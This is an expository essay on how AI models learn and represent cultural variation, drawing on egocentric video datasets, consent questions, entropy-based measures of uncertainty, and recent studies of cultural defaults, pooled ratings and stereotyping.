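Large collections of first-person video exist. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,670 hours of video from 931 people who wore head-mounted cameras for one to ten hours at a time. Teams in nine countries, including Colombia, India, Japan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, recruited the participants. Most of the video is unscripted and shows people cooking, shopping, working or playing games. Two years later, *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023) added 1,286 hours of skilled activities by 740 people in 13 cities. Cameras on tripods filmed the same people from the outside, and coaches and teachers recorded comments on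 how well they danced, cooked or repaired a bicycle. The comments point out details that an untrained viewer would miss, so they are much closer to teaching than captions are.

Ego4D and Ego-Exo4D both have gaps that matter for culture. The researchers consulted an American government survey of how people spend their time to decide which activities Ego4D should cover. The camera wearers mostly lived in cities and college towns, and the pandemic kept many of them at home and away from large public events. Limited battery life also skewed the video towards the busier parts of the day. Ego-Exo4D concentrates on activities that one person performs, which leaves out most of what happens when people eat from a shared bowl.

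The cameras also miss much of what the wearer experiences. A camera pointed down at the hands shows them well, but one at eye level misses what happens close to the body. Hands also block the view of the object they are holding. About 69% of Ego4D has sound, just over 1% records where the wearer was looking, and none of it records touch, taste or smell. Only 612 hours come from people who agreed to leave their faces unblurred. Blurring hides facial expressions, such as those that show a diner in Dakar who has put a knee up that something is wrong.

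Much of what a model learns from such video depends on the accompanying text. Workers at two sites in Africa wrote 3.85 million sentences about what Ego4D's camera wearers were doing, about 13 for every minute of video. A worker who saw a hand take a piece of fish might write that the wearer picks up the fish, without knowing that the cook had pushed the best piece towards her.

*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) reviews research up to July 2026. They find that models are still better at identifying visible objects than at interpreting actions or the camera wearer's intentions. They also warn that models trained on Western kitchens and English descriptions may do worse in other cultures. They mostly discuss applications such as assistants for people wearing smart glasses and robots that learn skills from people, and do not include modelling cultural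 differences as an application.

Other recent projects have similar aims. *RxBrain* (2026) uses 1,300 hours of video from a collection showing over 2,000 factory workers at their jobs to help train a model meant to control robots and other machines that act in the world. *Unique Lives, Shared World* (2025) comes closer to the idea of growing up somewhere, since it trains separate vision models on footage from individual people. Some of them filmed at least 30 hours in a week, but a week is a very small part of a life, and the project studies how models learn to see, not what they learn about customs.

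Some evidence suggests that training on more varied video would help. *VideoNorms* (2025) tested open video models on social norms in the United States and China. The models had more trouble identifying non-verbal evidence that someone had kept or broken a norm than verbal evidence. Larger models did no better, so increasing model size doesn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that training needs more culturally diverse video, but only a training experiment could show that this would work.

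### Who can agree to a recording

Ego4D's rules on consent are stricter than those for most material from the web. Camera wearers gave informed consent, could withdraw at any time, and could review their video and cut parts of it. Everyone else in a private setting normally had to agree too, and the researchers blurred faces in public places. Gao and colleagues collected MELLA's pictures from public websites and filtered out harmful content, but the people in the photographs had no comparable chance to refuse. The team plans to release the collection under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

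Consent to filming also doesn't settle what others may later infer from the film. The privacy study *EgoPrivacy* (2025) examined how much first-person video reveals about the person wearing the camera. Some participants in Ego-Exo4D had chosen not to disclose details like their age or ethnicity, so the researchers used labels from online workers who judged these people by their appearance. Somebody building a cultural dataset could assign people to groups in the same way, including people who had declined to state their group.

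These procedures rely on individual consent. A dancer can agree to appear in a video, but it is less clear that she can agree for everyone else who performs the dance, particularly if it belongs to a ceremony that outsiders don't normally see. Asking the community would be fairer, but somebody has to decide who speaks for it. That could be hard to settle for a dish like jollof rice, which several countries claim as their own.

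A model that learns on the spot would need fewer recordings. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that their agents keep what they learn from a demonstrator in their own memory, without sending it to a central server. A household robot that worked this way could learn how one family eats without adding the family's meals to a dataset, though the family would still have to accept being watched while they eat.

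## How a model could represent differences between groups

Suppose a household robot has to lay the table for a family it has never observed eating, and its only information is that the family comes from Senegal. Its designers could give it a single answer for each country, such as "hands" for Senegal. They could give it an estimate of how many Senegalese families eat with their hands and how many use spoons, in villages and in Dakar. Or they could build it to detect that it lacks this information about the family itself, and to ask.

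### One answer or a spread of answers

A single answer per country works for which side of the road people drive on, but it works much less well for customs. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compares answers to everyday cultural questions from different regions of India, and reports that all the regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. On the rest, any single answer for India would be wrong for at least one region. The models it tested tended to give the answers of central and northern India.

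A model can represent disagreement among people by holding a range of answers. Chakraborty and colleagues treat this as a separate ability from knowing facts about a culture. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale test it by comparing the range of a model's answers with the range of people's answers in the World Values Survey.

A model can also give a group's usual answer correctly and still misjudge how many people share it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the cultural consensus model to survey answers from ten countries and to language models' answers to the same questions, to check whether the models' consensus matched the people's and was as tight. Often the models' answers showed either no clear consensus or one that was far too tight. A model whose consensus is too tight may give a country's most common answer correctly but leave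 out everyone who disagrees with it.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measures how accurately models estimate differences between societies. It uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were. Each scenario put one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

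The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages. The models also predicted poorly which societies were more accepting, and for a typical scenario their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. Their predictions were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about differences that involve vulgarity.

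Telling models to exaggerate the differences between societies would make their guesses less accurate. A forecaster who knows little about each society does best by guessing close to the world average. If the forecaster's guesses correlate with the truth at 0.3, the squared errors are smallest when the guesses vary 0.3 times as much as the truth does. The models' guesses varied 0.43 to 0.49 times as much, so they were already too spread out for how weakly they correlated with the truth. To improve, the models would need to learn more about which societies differ, and on what.

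Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Algerians and Saudis gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. The survey is an imperfect benchmark because about 70% of respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Average ratings also don't show how much people within a society disagree.

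### Meta-cultural competence

Saha and colleagues think that adding more knowledge of particular cultures will never be enough. With so many small groups and changing customs, there will always be people a model's training did not cover. They want models to have meta-cultural competence, the ability to notice cultural differences and learn about an unfamiliar culture quickly. They take much of their account from the linguist Farzad Sharifian's work on people and adapt its three components to machines.

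Variational awareness means having a rough idea of which answers are possible and how likely each one is, even without knowing every group's answer. Explication means telling the user what the system currently understands about their culture and where it may be mistaken. Negotiation means learning the rest from the user with as few questions as possible. Saha and colleagues regard variational awareness as a property the model must get from training. Explication and negotiation belong to the whole system, including how it takes input from people.

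The robot needs all three. Without variational awareness, it would confidently lay out forks and never ask what the family prefers. If variational awareness were all it had, it could represent that families differ but would have no way to find out what this one wants.

### Uncertainty in bits

To measure variational awareness, Saha and colleagues use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

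Here p is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over all answers. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely.

People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in one-third. With no country named, the uncertainty is −(⅔ × log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ × log₂ ⅓) = 0.92 bits. Naming a country reduces it to zero. The measure, Δ, is the uncertainty with no country named minus the uncertainty with one named, averaged over countries. It should be positive wherever countries differ. The table shows the calculation for Kenya, where people drive on the left, using four imaginary models.

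| Model | Answer with no country named | Answer for Kenya | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the facts | "Right" at 0.67 (0.92 bits) | "Left" at 1.00 (0 bits) | +0.92 |
| Sure of a default | "Right" at 0.95 (0.29 bits) | "Left" at 0.70 (0.88 bits) | −0.59 |
| Aware of variation, wrong about Kenya | "Right" at 0.67 (0.92 bits) | "Right" at 0.95 (0.29 bits) | +0.63 |
| Aware of variation, knows nothing about Kenya | "Right" at 0.67 (0.92 bits) | "Right" at 0.67 (0.92 bits) | 0 |

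The model that is sure of a default answers correctly for Kenya, so it would score full marks on an ordinary benchmark. But it becomes less certain when it should become more certain, and it would almost always give the wrong answer to a British or Kenyan user who forgot to name a country. The model that is wrong about Kenya becomes more certain when it should but gives the wrong answer, so Δ can only supplement a test of knowledge.

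The model with no information about Kenya is harder to judge. Its uncertainty is justified, and it is the only one of the four with a good reason to request information. Saha and colleagues want their octopus to go back to listening when it is this uncertain, yet their measure does not reward the uncertainty. They do say that uncertainty should fall especially when the model has the answer. A fuller test would check that uncertainty falls for countries the model has learned about and stays high for the rest.

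Naming a group can also rightly raise uncertainty. In a region where half the countries drive on the left and half on the right, the uncertainty is 1 bit, slightly more than for the whole world. For each possible set of countries, the full formula compares the set's uncertainty with that of its members. Saha and colleagues simplify it to compare only the set of all countries with each country alone.

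With true figures for every country, the average Δ can't be negative, because pooled answers are never less uncertain than the individual countries' answers are on average. If a model's average Δ over all countries is negative, its general answer can't be a blend of its answers about particular countries. It may instead describe one country that the model defaults to when none is named.

Two other studies suggest that country is the United States. Eriksson and colleagues also had their models rate the scenarios with no society named. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the ones the same model gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, so the default is the models' own picture of America. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, compared the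 internal states of three smaller models when the question named a country and when it didn't. In all three, naming the United States changed the internal state least.

### Twenty-five questions for Llama

Saha and colleagues tried their measure on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using the questions described earlier about life in five countries. They recorded the probability the model gave to each possible one-word answer, first with no country named and then with each country named in turn.

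| Country | Questions on which uncertainty fell | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 24% | 44% |
| China | 40% | 44% |
| Kenya | 40% | 48% |
| India | 48% | 44% |
| United States | 48% | 36% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the middle column. With 25 questions, only Iran's figure is clearly worse than that. The United States has the lowest accuracy but ties for the best awareness score. This fits the claim that accuracy and awareness are different abilities, though five countries are too few to show how they are related. Llama showed little awareness of variation in food, units of measurement and the use of colours.

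Saha and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration and point out several of its weaknesses. The first word a model produces may not be its answer, and some words are more likely than others regardless of the question. Five countries don't represent the world well, and companies with closed models usually don't reveal the probabilities.

Adding a country to a question also changes its wording, and models are sensitive to wording. *Repertoires, Not Scores* proposes a measure called persistence that would help here. It divides how far a model's preferences shift between contexts that matter by how far they shift when only incidental details change. If naming Kenya moved Llama's answer no further than a trivial rewording did, the ratio would be about 1, and the shift would not show anything about what the model knows of Kenya. The paper also argues that people, too, answer differently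 in different settings, and that researchers should not count every change in a model's answers as a fault.

### Which countries resemble which

Someone who has never been to Gambia can make a good guess about what people there eat for dinner by thinking of Senegal, which surrounds it. A model could do the same if it represented which countries resemble one another. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests eight models on these similarities across 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency.

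In MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), researchers asked a model the same question about every country and recorded the probability it gave to each answer on a long list. They compared these probabilities across countries to map which countries the model treats as similar. The map's effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns it contains, and its spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree.

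| Subject | Distinct patterns | Agreement between countries | How countries compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High | Nearly all alike |
| Religion | Few | Low | Separate blocs around a few religions |
| Currency | Many | Low | Each mostly on its own |
| Food | Many | High | Shared staples with strong local variation |

All eight models put food in the same category as currency. Such a model might store ceebu jën under Senegal and jollof under Nigeria the way it stores the names of their currencies, without connecting the two dishes. It would then have no basis for inferring anything about the food of a country whose dishes it had not learned.

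The human evidence for this failing seems weaker than the models' agreement on it. When 80 people from 16 regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, they too placed national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end. Their ranking doesn't show whether countries fall into clusters, and the variation they expected may differ from the actual variation. Some cuisines are surely similar to each other, but that doesn't follow from this ranking.

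Size made little difference. Llama's 8B version did better than its 70B version, and Gemma's 2B and 9B versions scored about the same. GPT-2, from 2019, treated countries as alike on every subject. The researchers didn't test any large commercial models and asked every question in English, so these results can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 make the same mistake about food.

### One picture, two verdicts

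A distribution can also mislead if it mixes groups. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a benchmark called VOIR DIRE. Developers increasingly use models to grade other models' output, and usually check the graders against human ratings. Lee and colleagues asked whose ratings developers use for this check.

Lee and colleagues use 626 items, each pairing a generated picture with a question that asks for an opinion on a five-point scale. Half the pictures show food, clothing or buildings in an American setting, and the other half show their counterparts in mainland China. One subject is convenience-store food, which Lee and colleagues say Americans associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered the questions.

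Raters within each group agreed well with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the Americans scored 0.86 and the Chinese 0.74. Between the groups, the ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups placed the pictures in the same culture with similar confidence, so they agreed about what they were looking at.

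If American raters give a picture 1 and Chinese raters give it 5, the pooled rating is 3, which nobody chose. A model that always answered 3 would match that rating perfectly. The six models in the study behaved somewhat like this. On average, they rated American pictures 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, whereas the American raters rated them 2.20 points higher and the Chinese raters 0.85 points lower. The models also seldom gave a 1 or a 2. Asking them to judge as if they were American or Chinese helped only partly, and showing them examples of one group's ratings did not correct the problem.

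Keeping the full spread of ratings doesn't preserve differences between groups unless the groups stay separate. Suppose equal numbers of American and Chinese raters choose between "good" and "bad". If every American says "bad" and every Chinese rater says "good", the pooled uncertainty is 1 bit, and knowing a rater's group removes all of it. If each group splits evenly, the pooled uncertainty is still 1 bit, but knowing the group removes none of it. A model trained on the pooled ratings could not tell these cases apart.

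The correlation of −0.12 doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in ordinary life, because Lee and colleagues chose 360 of the items to split the groups. Both groups gave clearly high or clearly low ratings to the other 266. There were also only ten raters. A small check with real photographs found the same disagreement, but weaker. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) give a better idea of how often pooled labels mislead in practice, at least on safety. In the sets of safety ratings they examined, about 10% of items were likely to pass as safe if the raters did not adequately represent different cultures.

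Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a model's agreement with each group separately. This is easy with two groups but harder with the thousands of small groups Saha and colleagues have in mind, most of which will never have five raters.

### The same measure with pictures

Saha and colleagues apply their measure only to text, although they insist that culture is multimodal. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the measure might extend to pictures. Naming a group should shift a model's answers in the same way as showing a picture of the group's setting.

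Suppose the question is what people will use to eat a meal. The model gets the question alone, then with the words "a family meal in a Senegalese village", then with a photograph of such a meal before anyone has started eating. The last two rows show two models that respond differently to the photograph.

| What the model receives | Hands | Spoon | Chopsticks | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
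| The question alone | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.49 bits |
| The setting in words | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| The photograph, model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| The photograph, model B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 bits |

The photograph reduces model B's uncertainty exactly as much as the words do, but it makes a different answer most likely. Comparing only the uncertainties would miss this, so the test also needs to compare the probabilities of each answer. One way is to add up the absolute differences between the probabilities and halve the total, which gives 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are completely different. The difference between the photograph and the words is 0.30 for model A and 0.60 for model B.

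This would show more than a drop in score does. If the answers with the photograph stayed close to those for the question alone, the model probably did not recognise the setting. If the model confidently gave different answers, it may have mistaken the setting for another one.

The words and the photograph would also have to match. A good model should respond differently to the name "Senegal" and a picture of a courtyard, because the name also covers restaurants in Dakar. A picture of dinner would convey social class whether or not the researcher wanted it to, as the photographs of homes did for Howard and colleagues.

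### Asking and believing the answer

People rarely tell a chatbot their nationality, so a model often has to rely on hints. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests models in conversations that give no hint of the user's background, hint at it indirectly, or state it outright. For one question about a picture, an American should get the answer in Fahrenheit and a French person in Celsius. The models could infer the user's background but failed to use it in their replies.

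The language of a question can hint at which culture it concerns, but models don't always use that hint. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, but it gave the correct local answer, green, when the question mentioned Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports performance gaps of more than 10% between questions that state the cultural context and questions that leave it implicit, in most of the models tested. These models had the local knowledge but did not always apply it when the context was implicit.

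The 170-country study provides the clearest evidence about asking users questions. GPT-4o simulated users with the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on the map of countries, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Aya 8B improved only when the researchers told it to ask about the user's background. However, simulated users never tire of questions, and with only six models, other differences between model families could explain much of the link between results on the map and the recipes. Seven of the volunteers read some of the conversations and found the recipes repetitive and clichéd.

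A system that asks questions must also determine whether to accept the answers. Arif and colleagues tested this with 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model's task is to state what the host should do. According to the description, Indonesians put presents aside to open later. The researchers sometimes added a false statement that people there open them immediately.

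The table shows how often the models' free advice matched the description.

| What the question included | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the true custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Llama and Gemma still contained the relevant knowledge despite the false statement. When Arif and colleagues blocked the statement from influencing the rest of the network, the share of matching answers returned almost to its level when the models were given only the country. Further training on examples with false statements raised the share to between 85% and 93%, even for countries not in the training examples.

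A model that resists statements contradicting what it has learned is less likely to be misled by a carelessly written web page, but the same resistance could be harmful in conversation. The source says that Indonesians generally don't open presents at once, though some Indonesian families surely do. If a user says that hers does, her statement contradicts the description but is still true. A model that has learned to resist every such statement would correct her about her own family. For negotiation to work, the model has to distinguish a claim about a country, which it can check against what it knows, from a person's account of their own home.

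### From a group to one of its members

Even a perfectly accurate distribution describes a group, while a robot setting the table serves one family. If 80% of similar families eat with their hands, a robot that always acts on the most likely answer will lay no spoons for any of them. Families who use spoons will have their table set wrong every time, and the robot's choices will hide the variation within the group.

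Training models to maximise Δ could make this worse. The true uncertainty for these families is 0.72 bits. A model that became completely certain of "hands" would get a higher Δ than one that stopped at 0.72, even though its prediction would be a cruder stereotype. A model's uncertainty should not fall below the level that reflects the actual disagreement within the group.

Models already tend towards stereotypes when a prompt gives them an identity. Chang, Qu and Li found stereotyped results when they asked a model to write metaphors for abstract ideas in five cultural settings. *Localized Cultural Knowledge* also reports that answers that were more accurate for a place were less varied. Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since there are fewer right answers about one country than about the world, but a model asked for ten Senegalese dinners should not list ceebu jën ten times.

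Saha and colleagues suggest treating culture as a starting estimate, which the system uses when it knows nothing else about a person and revises as it learns more. Suppose the family asks the robot to wash the dinner spoons, a request that nine in ten spoon-using families would make but only one in ten families that eat with their hands. That request should count for more than the family's nationality, because it lowers the probability that they eat with their hands from 80% to (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31%.

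The group estimate still affects anyone who hasn't spoken yet, and for some decisions a wrong first guess does lasting damage. If a robot sets a table without spoons for a family that uses them, it can fetch some. But a system that screens job applicants by what people from their country usually value may reject the ones it misjudged before they can correct it. Asking people where they come from can also be unwelcome, and it is often unnecessary, since the robot can ask whether the family would like spoons.
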